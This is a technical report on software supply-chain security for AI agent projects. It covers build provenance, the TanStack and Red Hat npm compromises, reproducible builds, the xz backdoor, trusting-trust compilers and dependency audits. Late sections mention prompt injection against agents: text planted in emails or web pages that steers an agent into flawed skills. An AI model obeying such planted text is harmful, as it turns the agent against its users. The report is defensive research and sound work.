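SLSA also has acknowledged limits that no level removes. It does not assess whether a workflow's triggers are safe or its permissions too broad, so it did not cover the job that ran the attacker's proposal. The same mistake can expose publishing credentials even without a cache. Provenance does not show whether the source has vulnerabilities or whether an attacker had already compromised a dependency. Most importantly, once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted workflow, no later check of the attestation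 can detect it, because the record is accurate. A policy that required the expected builder, repository and workflow would have accepted all 84 versions.

GitHub has since closed some of these openings. GitHub (2026) announced in June that its standard action for fetching source code would block the most common unsafe way of fetching an outsider's proposal in a privileged job. The change does not cover jobs that fetch the code by other means or start from other events. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* reports that from 26 June, jobs started by untrusted events could read the main branch's cache but not write to it. GitHub's own list of improvements, in Ose and Steindler's (2026) *阻断针对npm和GitHub Actions的供应链攻击*, also includes read-only caches. This blocks the method the TanStack attacker used to plant the files. GitHub's ordinary build jobs still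 don't meet L3, because a job's own steps can request its publishing identity.

An attack on Red Hat's npm packages three weeks after the TanStack attack worked differently. According to getcommit.dev's *OIDC Provenance Didn't Save TanStack or Red Hat*, the attacker took over a GitHub account, added commits detached from the project's history and started the existing pipeline, which republished 32 packages with malware and valid attestations. Isolating builds from each other would not have prevented this, because the pipeline built exactly the source it received. The Source Track might have helped, because a policy that accepts only reviewed commits from the main branch could have rejected the detached ones. The same policy would have accepted the TanStack build, which came from a legitimate commit.

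### Whoever controls the pipeline

Nine days before the TanStack attack, the Node.js developer Matteo Collina argued in *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026) that provenance shows a package came from the maintainer's account or pipeline, but not that the maintainer meant to publish it. He cited the Axios attack, in which attackers posing as a company invited the maintainer to a fake Slack workspace and persuaded him to install malware that gave them his logged-in browser sessions. In his view, an attestation in such a case is "worse than useless" because it makes a malicious package look credible.

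Provenance shows which pipeline produced a package, so an attacker who gains control of that pipeline can release malicious versions with valid provenance. This happened with TanStack, and AsyncAPI's genuine release jobs had the same weakness. Santos-Grueiro's census of npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 found 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the project's own trusted publisher.

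Collina overstates what the Axios case shows, however. He writes that provenance would have confirmed "exactly the right person", but earlier Axios releases had come through a trusted publisher and the malicious ones had no provenance. A tool that checked for the missing record would have flagged both malicious versions. A more careful attacker could have avoided this, since anyone who controls the maintainer's npm account can also replace the trusted publisher.

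The 119 versions are also few compared with the census's 4,229 malicious versions. Most attackers still don't go through the project's pipeline, and provenance can be useful against them because it forces them to either leave a visible gap in the provenance records or take over the build.

### The failed runs

Both workflow runs that published malicious packages in the TanStack attack ended with the status "failure", a sign that was public from the start. The malware had broken TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its official publishing step, but the malware had already uploaded the packages on its own.

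A check for this would compare which run published a version with how that run ended, both of which are public. A version from a failed run needs an explanation. At TanStack, npm received the first packages at 19:20:39 UTC, and GitHub marked the run as failed eight seconds later. An alert at that point would have come more than five minutes before the second set of packages and half an hour before the outside report. According to SLSA, standard tools for verifying provenance do not check the run's status.

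The check is easy to run, but a careful attacker could evade it. Linsley counts the broken tests among the things TanStack "got lucky on", since malware that let the tests pass could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Some legitimate releases would also trigger the check, for instance when a job publishes a package and then fails while updating a website. It therefore works better as an alert for maintainers than as a rule that blocks installation.

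Linsley suggests two changes that don't depend on the attacker's mistakes. A person could review each publication, or a tool could detect packages published from an unexpected workflow step. Trusted publishing alone does neither. Ose and Steindler report that npm now supports staged publishing, the approval step that GitHub announced in December 2025. With it, an approver at TanStack would have received requests for 42 packages from a run that had just failed.

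### How many packages carry attestations

Most packages have no provenance record. Solarin and colleagues checked the latest release of packages on npm, PyPI, Rust's crates.io and RubyGems, and found attestations or equivalent records for between 2.0% and 6.6%, depending on the registry. Their figures date from spring 2026 and include huge numbers of little-used packages.

Adoption is higher among active projects. Santos-Grueiro sampled packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and early September 2026. On npm, 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones had published at least one release with provenance. On PyPI, 40% of sampled packages had an attestation on at least one release, although one of the underlying samples favoured frequent publishers. The four-release minimum excluded about half of the popular packages he considered and most of the random ones,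 so these percentages describe well-maintained software, not the whole registry.

PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of uploads that year included an attestation and that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing. When attestations launched in late 2024, Sigstore reported that just over 5% of PyPI's 360 most popular projects had them. Adoption has grown quickly since then, partly because projects using trusted publishing usually get attestations without extra work.

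Setup problems account for some of the gaps. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, warns that a mismatched address or inconsistent capitalization can silently break npm provenance. It also advised critical projects not to rely on trusted publishing yet, partly because anyone who takes over an account can switch it off.

Neither survey reports agent projects separately, and provenance records for individual projects are uneven. LiteLLM adopted attestations after the March attack, but Santos-Grueiro counted 56 legitimate releases without one within 90 days of the attack. A missing attestation on a LiteLLM release in those months therefore didn't indicate an attack. OpenClaw's *Release policy* mentions identity tokens and signing as parts of publication but doesn't list an npm or Sigstore attestation among the promised records.

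Few users would notice a missing attestation, because the main JavaScript installers do not require one by default. With npm, users have to run a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, after installation. The command shows which of a project's packages have verified attestations, according to *Are we attested yet?*, a site that tracks the 500 most-downloaded npm packages. By the time a user runs it, a malicious install script may already have run.

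pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, can check before installation. Since November 2025 it has offered a setting that blocks a release if the package's earlier releases came with stronger evidence. It is off by default, and Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned it on. He tested it on the latest versions of 1,000 popular packages and 997 recently updated ones. It blocked 1.6% of the popular installs and 7.6% of the others. One release of semver, a package for comparing version numbers, caused 14 of the 16 popular failures. A maintainer had published it by hand in 2023 to fix a vulnerability in an older series, and pnpm treated the missing provenance as a possible takeover.

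The setting also misses many attacks. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and included 41 malicious releases. The rule flagged 17 of those releases, from 5 of the attacks. It could not flag LiteLLM's malicious versions because the project had no earlier attestations to compare them with. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule by adding their own evidence, since pnpm checks only the kind of evidence a release has, not whether it points to the right repository. The setting is therefore worth using for people who can investigate the occasional blocked install, but a package that passes it may still be malicious.

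### What OpenClaw's releases record

OpenClaw's release records are more detailed than an npm attestation. Besides the signed tag, OpenClaw attaches validation results, dependency reports and checks of the published packages to each GitHub release. These identify the version the project tested and the files it shipped. For selected official plugins, full validation builds and records the archives intended for npm, and the publishing job uses those same files. This prevents a second build from producing something different from what the project tested.

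The records also separately identify the commit that is a candidate for release, the version of the tests run on it, and the version of the tools that publish it. The tests normally come from the candidate commit, so if someone changes a test to let a bad release through, the change is visible there. The publishing tools come from a separately protected version.

The release comes with an archive of dependency evidence that contains lockfiles for OpenClaw's npm packages. The npm package itself has no lockfile. Companies that repackage OpenClaw can check that the archive names the commit they are using and that each lockfile matches its recorded hash. Some of these lockfiles are incomplete because they omit OpenClaw's own packages from the same release, and repackagers are instructed to reject them.

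OpenClaw publishes only after its full validation run succeeds, and the publishing job cannot waive this requirement. TanStack's workflow also skipped its official publishing step when tests failed, but the malware bypassed that step. OpenClaw's rule likewise controls only its own publishing step. The separate approval for publication adds protection if the registry accepts packages only from a job that has received that approval.

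OpenClaw's maintainers also have a command that watches a release in progress and stops with a warning when a publishing job fails or needs approval. It is similar to the check that would have exposed the TanStack attack, but it follows a release that a maintainer has started, and the TanStack maintainers had only merged two ordinary fixes. To catch a similar attack, OpenClaw would need an alert for any new version on npm that doesn't match a release it approved.

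The main weakness of these records is that OpenClaw's own pipeline produces them and its own release page hosts them. Someone who took over both could publish a malicious package with matching evidence. An npm attestation would add an identity that GitHub and Sigstore confirm, and a public log entry that OpenClaw's maintainers can't rewrite. It would not rule out a compromised pipeline, as TanStack found. To rule that out, someone outside the project has to rebuild the package and compare the result.

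## Reproducible builds

Anyone who doesn't want to rely on a project's own records can rebuild the package elsewhere and compare the two files. This works only if the build gives the same result each time. The Reproducible Builds project, which grew out of work on the Linux distribution Debian in 2013, set the usual criterion for calling a build reproducible.

### The criterion

Under Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can make bit-for-bit identical copies of the files the project specifies. The source is usually one commit or an archive of the code. The environment includes the dependencies and their versions, the build options, and any computer settings that affect the result. The project chooses which files must match, normally programs, packages or disk images but not build logs. People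 check for a match by comparing the files' hashes.

The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Reproducible Build* reserves the term "verified reproducible build" for a result that an independent party has reproduced, so a project can have a reproducible build that nobody has verified.

A build is reproducible only if rebuilding the same source produces an identical package. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) rebuilt popular Python releases with Macaron, an open-source tool from Oracle. Macaron produced a package for 68% of the releases, but only 15.4% of those packages were identical to the published file.

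A lockfile fixes which outside code goes into a build, but the build may still not be reproducible, because its output can contain the date, a folder name or traces of a compiler that the lockfile does not list.

Signed provenance identifies the build that produced a file, but users have to trust the platform that signed the record. With a reproducible build, they can check the claim themselves by rebuilding the file from source and comparing the two copies. Provenance still helps because it records which commit to build from.

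Solarin and colleagues add that someone who has only the published package must be able to work out its source, environment and build instructions. Otherwise the build cannot be verified, even if it is reproducible on the maintainer's computer.

### What makes two builds differ

| What varies | How it changes the package | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Archives store a time for each file, and some compilers add the build date | Set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a variable that gives build tools one fixed time to use instead of the clock |
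| File order | File systems list the same folder in different orders, and archiving tools keep the order they receive | Sort the files before packing them |
| Permissions and owners | Archives copy these from the builder's computer | Write fixed values, as npm does |
| Paths | Compilers can record a folder such as /home/alice/project | Remove the path, as Rust's build tools can, or build in an agreed folder |
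| Language and time zone | These settings change dates and text encoding | Fix both settings for the build |
| Compiler versions | A new version can generate different code from the same source | Record the exact versions and install the same ones |
| Bundlers, which combine many source files into a few | The output depends on the bundler's version, the order of its inputs and the identifiers it generates | Fix the version and settings, sort the inputs and derive identifiers from file contents |
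| Downloads during the build | The file at an address can change or disappear | Fetch files in advance, check their hashes, keep copies and build without network access |

The most common cause of unreproducible builds depends on which builds are compared. Benedetti, Solarin and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems*, packaged the same source more than once while varying conditions such as the time, language settings and file order. A 2026 survey, *reproducible builds in language package managers*, reports that timestamps caused 87.7% of the failures Benedetti's team found on PyPI.

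Solarin and colleagues compared their rebuilds with the files that maintainers had published, so their compilers and other tools could differ from those the maintainers used. In 134 packages that did not match exactly, they identified 185 causes. Different versions of build tools or dependencies accounted for 47, changes that the release job made to the source for 38, and files generated by extra steps in the release job for 28. Only 18 were timestamps. Setting a fixed build time makes a maintainer's own builds repeatable, but an outsider trying to reproduce them also needs to know exactly what the release job did.

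### Tracing a difference

Suppose that Ana and Ben both want to check version 2.2.1 of a small Python package.

1. Each fetches the release tag, and they compare the full commit hash it points to, because a project can move a tag.
2. Each runs the same build command, which produces a wheel, the archive format that Python's installer uses. The SHA-256 hashes of the two wheels differ.
3. They run diffoscope, a program that unpacks archives and shows where their contents diverge. The Python code is identical. The files' modification times differ, and so does a line naming the tool that made the wheel: one has version 75.6.0 of setuptools and the other has a later version. A file called RECORD also differs, but only because it lists the hashes of the other files.
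4. They trace the tool version to the project's configuration, which asks for setuptools without saying which version. Ben's computer had downloaded a newer one.
5. Both install version 75.6.0, set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH to the time of the commit and build again. The hashes now match, and they can compare them with the hash of the file on PyPI.

If diffoscope had shown an extra line in a Python file, that line would have needed an explanation before either wheel could be trusted. Even a harmless difference takes time to explain. Solarin and colleagues spent 30 to 60 minutes on each package in their first round of analysis.

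Dietrich and White traced a mismatch in freezegun, a Python library for faking the time in tests. They rebuilt version 1.5.2 with Macaron and with OSS Rebuild, Google's rebuilding software. OSS Rebuild started from the commit the release tag pointed to. Macaron followed the provenance record to the commit that had started the release job. The job had not yet raised the version number at that commit, so Macaron's build succeeded but produced version 1.5.1. Macaron's developers have since fixed the problem.

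### Independent rebuilders

An independent rebuilder is someone outside the project who rebuilds its published packages from source on separate machines. Users can compare a rebuilt package with the original or, if the rebuilder offers downloads, install the rebuilt one.

According to SLSA, an attack confined to one platform, such as the tampered cache at TanStack, does not reach a rebuilder who doesn't share that platform. A rebuilder working from TanStack's recorded commit would have produced clean packages that did not match the 84 malicious ones. Anyone who installed the rebuilder's packages would have been safe, but npm users would have been protected only if their installer had waited for the comparison. Outsiders reported the attack within half an hour of the first upload, so rebuilders would have needed to be about as fast to add much protection.

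The attack on Red Hat's packages would have been harder to catch by rebuilding from source, because the malware was in the commits and a rebuild would have reproduced it. A malicious build tool can also go undetected if the original builder and the rebuilder download it from the same registry. Benedetti and colleagues acknowledge that malicious code in the source or the build tools may build reproducibly.

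Adding rebuilders helps if they run on different machines under different operators. Benedetti and colleagues give the example of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose build systems an attacker is unlikely to compromise all at once. If one result differs from the others, investigators can start with the system that produced it.

*Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025) describes Google's service, the best-known rebuilder for language registries. The service automatically infers how a PyPI, npm or Rust package was probably built, rebuilds it and compares the result with the published file. Before comparing, it removes differences such as archive compression, so a match does not always mean the files are byte-for-byte identical. Google then publishes signed provenance for the rebuild, without any work from the maintainers. If the automation fails, people can write the build instructions by hand.

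OSS Rebuild will not attest to a published package that contains code missing from the public repository. But a missing attestation is weak evidence of tampering. According to Google's *OSS Rebuild* page, the service covers only the most popular packages, and many untampered packages fail to rebuild.

Solarin and colleagues compared OSS Rebuild with their own tool on 600 packages from the three registries. OSS Rebuild verified 26% and their tool verified 55%. OSS Rebuild did better on the npm packages it officially supports, with 46% against 39%, because its build instructions are tailored to individual packages and can handle bundled JavaScript. The researchers tested one version of OSS Rebuild and ran it themselves, so Google's own results may be better. Of the supported npm packages, 48% could not be verified by either tool.

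### Debian's rate and policy

Debian is far ahead of the language registries. In September 2013, 24% of its packages were reproducible in the first mass rebuild, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers*. Volunteers then spent a decade fixing timestamps, file order and similar problems, often one package at a time.

Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced in May that Debian no longer allows new packages into "testing", the collection that becomes its next release, if it cannot reproduce them. Packages already in testing may not become less reproducible. In a follow-up message, Gevers said that maintainers could request exceptions, which the team hopes will become fewer.

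Debian tests reproducibility in two ways. The first is a stress test that builds each package under deliberately varied conditions. For this test on ordinary PC processors, Reproducible Builds lists 36,485 packages (95.4%) as reproducible, 1,256 (3.3%) as building with differences and 353 (0.9%) as failing to build. The second test, run by the service reproduce.debian.net, tries to recreate the packages Debian distributes, using records of the original build environment. Gevers argues that the second test matters more to users because it covers the files they install. Debian's new rule relies on reproduce.debian.net.

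*Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (Sibaud, 2026) reported in May that, among packages in testing that run on any processor, 23,371 were reproducible and 414 were not, a rate of just over 98%. That rate excludes packages compiled for a particular processor, which are usually harder to reproduce.

Debian builds packages on its own machines and records the tools and versions it used, while npm and PyPI accept files built anywhere. Python packages can be much more reproducible when one project controls the build. In Nix, a Linux package collection, the share of reproducible Python packages rose from 27.64% in December 2017 to 98.28% in April 2023, according to *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale* (2025).

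### Measurements on npm and PyPI

Published rates for npm and PyPI range from about 10% to nearly 100%, mostly because researchers have measured different things.

| Study | What it compared | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benedetti and colleagues | Repeated builds by the researchers under varied conditions | Almost all identical | 12.2% identical, or 98% after changes to the tools |
| Solarin and colleagues, packages without provenance | A rebuild and the published file, ignoring differences in a fixed list of non-executable parts | 52.9% of completed rebuilds, about 27% of packages tried | 64.6% of completed rebuilds, about 32% of packages tried |
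| Dietrich and White, popular releases without compiled code | A rebuild and the published file, byte for byte | Not studied | 15.4% of completed rebuilds with Macaron and 19.1% with OSS Rebuild, about 10% to 11% of releases tried |

Benedetti and colleagues sampled 4,000 packages per registry and tested whether repeating the packaging step produces the same output, but did not compare that output with the file on the registry. npm does well on this test because its packaging tool writes fixed values into the archive. The lower figure from Solarin and colleagues is more relevant to whether an npm download matches its source.

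Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the latest version of each package as of May 2026. Rebuilds matched more often for packages with provenance. On npm, 73.2% of completed rebuilds matched, or 53% of the packages tried. The provenance records accounted for little of the difference. When the researchers ignored the records and guessed the source commit for the same packages, the match rate fell by only 1.5 percentage points on npm and 3.6 on PyPI. Projects that publish provenance probably have tidier build processes.

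The researchers also tested whether outsiders could rerun a project's own release job, using 105 npm packages and 105 Rust packages. Rerunning the job improved the result for four npm packages and one Rust package, and turned a mismatch into an exact match only once. In about nine out of ten cases, packages that normally rebuilt without trouble failed to build this way.

Dietrich and White's byte-for-byte rates come from 10,449 releases of 2,130 packages. They argue that an alarm for every mismatch would be useless because engineers would soon ignore it. Their tool removes differences that should not affect behaviour, such as code comments, line endings and the name of a recognised build tool. It accepted 60.2% of Macaron's rebuilds and 78.9% of OSS Rebuild's, counting only those where the source code also matched. The tool makes checking far more practical, but users have to trust its rules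 for what to ignore. The researchers reviewed those rules by hand and have no machine-checked proof that they are safe.

Python also has no standard way to record a build so that others can repeat it. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, thinks Python's tools could record this without extra work for the people who upload packages. He adds that a record of the tools used would be useful even if a rebuild did not match exactly, because users could see whether a build had used a tool later found to be compromised.

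### Malicious source: xz, 2024

A matching rebuild shows that a package corresponds to a particular source, but the source can be malicious. In 2024 an attacker who had become a maintainer of xz, a compression tool included in most Linux distributions, hid a backdoor in its official releases.

Benedetti and colleagues describe how the attacker split the code between the public repository and the release archives. The repository contained the malicious program, disguised as a damaged archive for testing how xz handles bad files. The program did nothing without instructions from a build configuration file that was missing from the repository. The attacker included the resulting build script in the source archive published with each release.

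Debian's reproducibility tests did not detect the backdoor because they used the release archive as the source, so every rebuild ran the same malicious script and produced the same result. A build from the repository would not have activated the backdoor, and comparing it with a build from the archive could have exposed the difference.

Debian now has a check for this earlier step. According to a Reproducible Builds report reposted on longform.social, a service called Debaudit tests whether Debian's source packages are themselves faithful. Suozzo suggests that OSS Rebuild could also spot a backdoor like the one in xz by monitoring builds for unusual behaviour. This is plausible, but his announcement gives no results from such a test.

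A comparison with the repository would still miss an attack contained entirely in the repository. Someone would have to read the code to find it.

### A compromised compiler

Rebuilders can also agree on a bad result if they all use the same compromised compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described this attack in his 1984 Turing Award lecture.

Thompson's compiler adds a backdoor when it compiles the program that checks passwords. When it compiles its own source code, it inserts the code for both of these changes into the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source, because the compiled version will keep adding them to new versions. Everyone who uses that compiler to build the password program from its clean source code gets the same compromised program.

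David A. Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, checks a compiler using a second, independently developed one. C(s) denotes the program that compiler C produces from source code s. Let A be the compiler under suspicion, s its published source, and T the second compiler. If A compiled itself, then A = A(s).

1. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, B = T(s). B's file will differ from A's because T translates code differently. If T works correctly, though, B will behave as s specifies.
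2. Compile s with B to get B(s).
3. Compare B(s) with A.

If A faithfully implements its source s, A and B are two translations of the same compiler and should produce the same output from the same source, so B(s) = A(s) = A. If A contains Thompson's trick and T does not, B(s) will be clean and differ from A.

The method requires repeatable compilation, because otherwise an untampered compiler could fail the comparison. T can have faults, but it must compile s correctly and must not contain the same trick. A match shows that A corresponds to its source, but not that the source is harmless.

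In a JavaScript agent, the TypeScript compiler and the bundler pose the same risk as Thompson's compiler. Dietrich and White use a related idea for Python packages. If different build tools produce equivalent packages, users no longer have to trust the particular tool the maintainer used.

### Agent projects

OpenClaw's npm package is mostly JavaScript compiled from TypeScript and bundled. To reproduce it, an outsider would need the commit, the lockfile, the versions of Node.js and the build tools, and the exact commands. OpenClaw already publishes some of this. Its releases come from signed tags, and its *Release policy* says the dependency report records the hash of the source lockfile.

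OpenClaw also keeps release records in a separate repository. According to the README (OpenClaw, 2026), the repository contains commits, links to build runs, and file names and sizes, but no raw logs or descriptions of the full build environment. A rebuilder would therefore have to reconstruct the environment from the project's build files.

OpenClaw publishes the same plugin archives that it tested, but this doesn't show that the archives match the source code. Even if OpenClaw's own package matched its source, the hundreds of dependencies that npm installs separately would each need their own check.

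Some agents and many of their dependencies include native binaries, which are programs compiled for one kind of processor and operating system. Studies disagree on how much harder native binaries are to reproduce. Benedetti and colleagues found almost no difference when they repeated builds themselves, but Solarin and colleagues found that packages with compiled code matched the published file far less often. The second result matters more to users because an outsider rarely knows exactly which compiler the maintainer used.

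Some programming languages make reproducible builds easier. Since 2023, Go's compiler and tools have been bit-for-bit identical no matter which computer builds them, and Go programs without C code can be reproducible across platforms. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers*, Andrew Ayer has independently checked more than 2,672 builds of Go's tools, and all of them matched.

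Developers sign desktop apps with a private key, and because an outsider can't recreate the signature, a fair comparison has to leave it out. OpenClaw builds its Mac app from public tags with public packaging scripts, but a rebuilder would also need the same versions of Apple's development tools. App stores can break reproducible builds too. In October 2025, Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that Google's Play Store had done so for the messaging app Signal.

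A container image packages a program with the operating-system files it needs. OpenClaw publishes images for Docker, a widely used program for running containers. If the build installs whatever system packages are current that day, two builds a week apart will probably differ. Developers can avoid this by specifying the starting image by its hash and installing packages from a dated copy of the package archive. Reproducible Builds' *Formal definition* points out that a container image takes the results of other builds as its source. Identical images therefore show that both builders used the same components, but not that each component matches its source code.

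The evidence OpenClaw publishes is not enough to verify that its builds are reproducible. Its release policy promises neither a reproducible build nor a comparison with an outside rebuild. Dietrich and White also report one failed rebuild of LiteLLM with each of their tools. OSS Rebuild did not support the method that built version 1.83.13, and Macaron lacked a build tool that a test release of version 1.84.0 required. A failed rebuild leaves nothing to compare with the published file, but these failures don't suggest tampering. The large studies do not report results for agent projects as a group, so they don't establish that any other leading agent is verifiably reproducible.

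### Code written by a model

AI agents write many of the changes to OpenClaw, and the same prompt can produce different code each time. This does not prevent a reproducible build, because reproducibility is judged from the source code onward, and generated code becomes source code once a maintainer commits it to the repository. A rebuilder needs that code, but not the prompt, the model or the conversation that led to it.

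If a build calls a model to write code, the model becomes part of the build environment, and its output must be the same each time for the build to be reproducible. This is hard to guarantee with a hosted model because its operator can change or withdraw it. The simple remedy is to generate the code beforehand, review it and commit it.

Some information is still lost if nobody keeps the prompt. A reviewer can see what the code does but may not know what the developer asked for, so it is harder to tell a deliberate choice from a mistake. An investigator also can't check whether the model had read instructions that an attacker planted in a web page or bug report. A later developer who wants to change the code may not have the original requirements.

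Missing input matters more for ordinary code generators than for AI models. Many ordinary generators produce the same file each time from the same input and version, so a reviewer can check the short input, rerun the generator and compare the results. In the xz attack, the build script in the release archive was generated code whose input was missing from the repository. Rerunning a model on a saved prompt doesn't provide the same check, because the output can differ even if no one has tampered with the code. Saved prompts help people understand the code, but reviewers still have to read the code itself.

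## Auditing what an agent project depends on

A package that matches its source can still depend on outside code that contains mistakes. A dependency audit checks that code against published information about it. People expect three things from an audit, and a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the others.

| Job | What the auditor compares | What a clean result leaves open |
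|---|---|---|
| Find known vulnerabilities | Each package's version with published lists of flaws | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| Detect malware | Each version with lists of malicious releases, or the code itself with signs of harm | Malicious releases that nobody has noticed yet |
| Judge maintenance | Who looks after the package, and whether they still fix it | Whether the next release will be safe |

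Commands such as `npm audit` mainly do the first job.

### Matching versions to advisories

An advisory is a published notice about a flaw in a package. It names the package, the affected versions and usually the version that fixes the problem. Many advisories also carry a CVE number, an identifier from a shared international catalogue. A scanner uses them like this:

1. It works out every package the program installs, direct and transitive, with exact versions. Programmers call this resolving the dependency tree.
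2. It looks up each package name in an advisory database, such as OSV, which Google runs.
3. It compares the installed version with the range of versions in each advisory.
4. It reports every match, usually with a severity rating and the version to upgrade to.

OpenClaw itself has security advisories. OSV's *GHSA-vmqr-rc7x-3446* (2026), a command-injection advisory, covers every version of the npm package openclaw before 2026.2.22, so a scanner flags version 2026.1.30 but not 2026.2.26. The scanner does not check how the user has set up OpenClaw or whether the flawed code ever runs. It also relies on people to enter the affected version range correctly. According to a note in the advisory, the maintainers filled in the fixed version before they had released it.

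A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components and their versions, often with licences, suppliers and hashes. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. With an SBOM, a scanner doesn't have to identify the components itself, and someone who has only the finished program can check them again when new advisories appear. An SBOM doesn't show whether any component is safe, and it is only as accurate and complete as the information used to create it.

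Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, tested two popular SBOM generators on 2,414 open-source repositories in four programming languages. One was Trivy, the scanner that attackers used to get into LiteLLM. Earlier researchers had found that generators produce different lists for the same project, and Zhou and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the input. A project file names only direct dependencies and often gives a range of acceptable versions, so each generator has to guess the rest. When they gave the generators lockfiles instead, the lists were accurate and consistent.

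Even an accurate dependency list can miss code that developers have copied from one package into another. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (2026) describes this as a known blind spot of scanners that rely on a project's metadata. For example, OpenClaw's build uses the archiving package tar, which carries an embedded copy of another package, minizlib. When OpenClaw patched minizlib, it also had to change how it loads tar, or the embedded copy would have bypassed the patch. According to its documentation, OpenClaw's lockfile audits cover the packages listed in the lockfile, but not code bundled inside some of its release tools.

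### How many packages OpenClaw installs

OpenClaw's *Release performance sweep* lists how many packages a fresh installation of each release brought in. The developers installed each release into an empty folder with install scripts switched off and counted each combination of package name and version once.

| Release | Installed packages |
|---|---|
| 2026.1.30 | 605 |
| 2026.2.26 | 645 |
| 2026.3.31 | 438 |
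| 2026.4.29 | 392 |
| 2026.5.22 | 401 |
| 2026.5.27 | 371 |
| 2026.5.28 | 300 |

Version 2026.5.12 moved seven features out of the core program and into plugins: the connections to Slack, WhatsApp and the chat network Matrix; access to language models through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock, Bedrock Mantle and Anthropic Vertex; and the OpenShell sandbox. The packages each feature needs are now installed only with its plugin.

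Most of the reduction did not come from the plugins. The largest drop, 207 packages, came between the February and March releases. The count on 22 May was slightly higher than in late April, partly because that day's release made npm install all 12 editions of a graphics package, one for each type of computer. Version 2026.5.28 stopped doing that.

The figure of 300 is also a minimum, because someone who talks to OpenClaw through WhatsApp still has to install the WhatsApp plugin and its dependencies. The smaller core mainly helps people who were receiving code for services they never used. OpenClaw's security argument for the smaller core is that each package adds maintainers, downloads, compiled files and installation behaviour that the user has to trust.

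Comparable counts for other agents are scarce, and the published ones measure different things. *500 Lines vs. 50 Modules*, a blog post by a developer named Singh, gives OpenClaw "45+ dependencies", while OpenClaw's own count for January was 605. Singh was probably counting only the packages that the project names directly, in which case each one brought in about a dozen others on average. Anyone comparing two projects should check that both counts include these indirect (transitive) dependencies.

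Singh contrasts OpenClaw with NanoClaw, a personal agent with about 500 lines of core code. NanoClaw's creator, Cohen, told the technology news site VentureBeat that nobody reviews a codebase of half a million lines, and that this undermines what people rely on in open source. VentureBeat put OpenClaw at nearly 400,000 lines and reported that a person or an AI could audit NanoClaw's core in about eight minutes. The 500 lines don't include the outside code NanoClaw uses, including a WhatsApp library, a database and Apple's container software. NanoClaw has far less code of its own to read, but neither Singh nor VentureBeat gives the number of packages it installs, so it is unclear how much less there is to audit in total.

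### Whether the flaw can be reached

A program can include a vulnerable package without ever running the vulnerable code. Zhou and colleagues checked a set of scanner alerts by hand and judged 92.0% of them to be false positives, mostly for this reason. Keeping only the alerts where the program called the vulnerable function removed 61.9% of the false positives. Out of 100 alerts, that would leave about 35 false ones and at most eight real ones, so at least four in five would still be false.

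A vulnerability is reachable if input that an attacker controls can get to the vulnerable function. Many tools only check whether any chain of calls leads from the program to that function. Even this weaker test rules out most alerts. According to *SCARVA* (2026), VulTracer, which follows calls from function to function, removed 94% of the false positives of `npm audit`. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) cites a study of Maven, the main registry for Java, in which fewer than 1% of packages had a chain of calls to vulnerable code.

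A chain of calls to vulnerable code doesn't prove that an attack would work. In an example from *SCARVA*, the database program MongoDB includes a vulnerable version of the compression library Brotli and contains code that could call it, but its default settings never select that code.

A wrong verdict of "not reachable" is the more dangerous error, because it gives developers a reason to stop looking. Most tools reach the verdict by mapping which function calls which, without running the program. Python programs make many calls indirectly, for instance through functions passed as values, and the map can miss them. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) tests such verdicts by running the programs. If a function runs after the tool has ruled it out, the verdict was wrong. A function that doesn't run during the test might still run with other input, so the test can give only a minimum number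 of errors. Agents probably make the problem worse, since a language model decides while the program is running which tool to call and with what input.

The check is also hard to automate because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the main advisory databases often don't record which function is vulnerable. Software suppliers can publish a statement that a product is "not affected" by an advisory in a format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), but the format includes no check that the statement is true.

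### Vulnerable skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw's package count leaves out skills, which can bring dependencies of their own. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, examined all 48,682 skills, by 17,130 authors, that ClawHub listed in March 2026. They looked for mistakes by honest authors rather than for malicious skills. They assumed an attacker who cannot alter the skill and can only plant text in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent passes it to a flawed skill.

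The researchers first ran automatic scanners over the whole collection. One researcher then judged by hand all 3,428 cases that the four main scanners flagged, and a second independently judged samples of the same cases. Finally, they tried to exploit some of the flaws, 40 in a sandbox and others through a live agent working with 200 skills. They used harmless test code and fake credentials throughout.

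#### Dependencies

The dependency scan could cover only the 3,188 skills that came with a Python requirements file or an npm lockfile. Among those whose dependencies the scanner could resolve to exact versions, 49.6% depended on a version with a known vulnerability. These 1,555 skills make up only 3.2% of ClawHub because most skills declare no dependencies.

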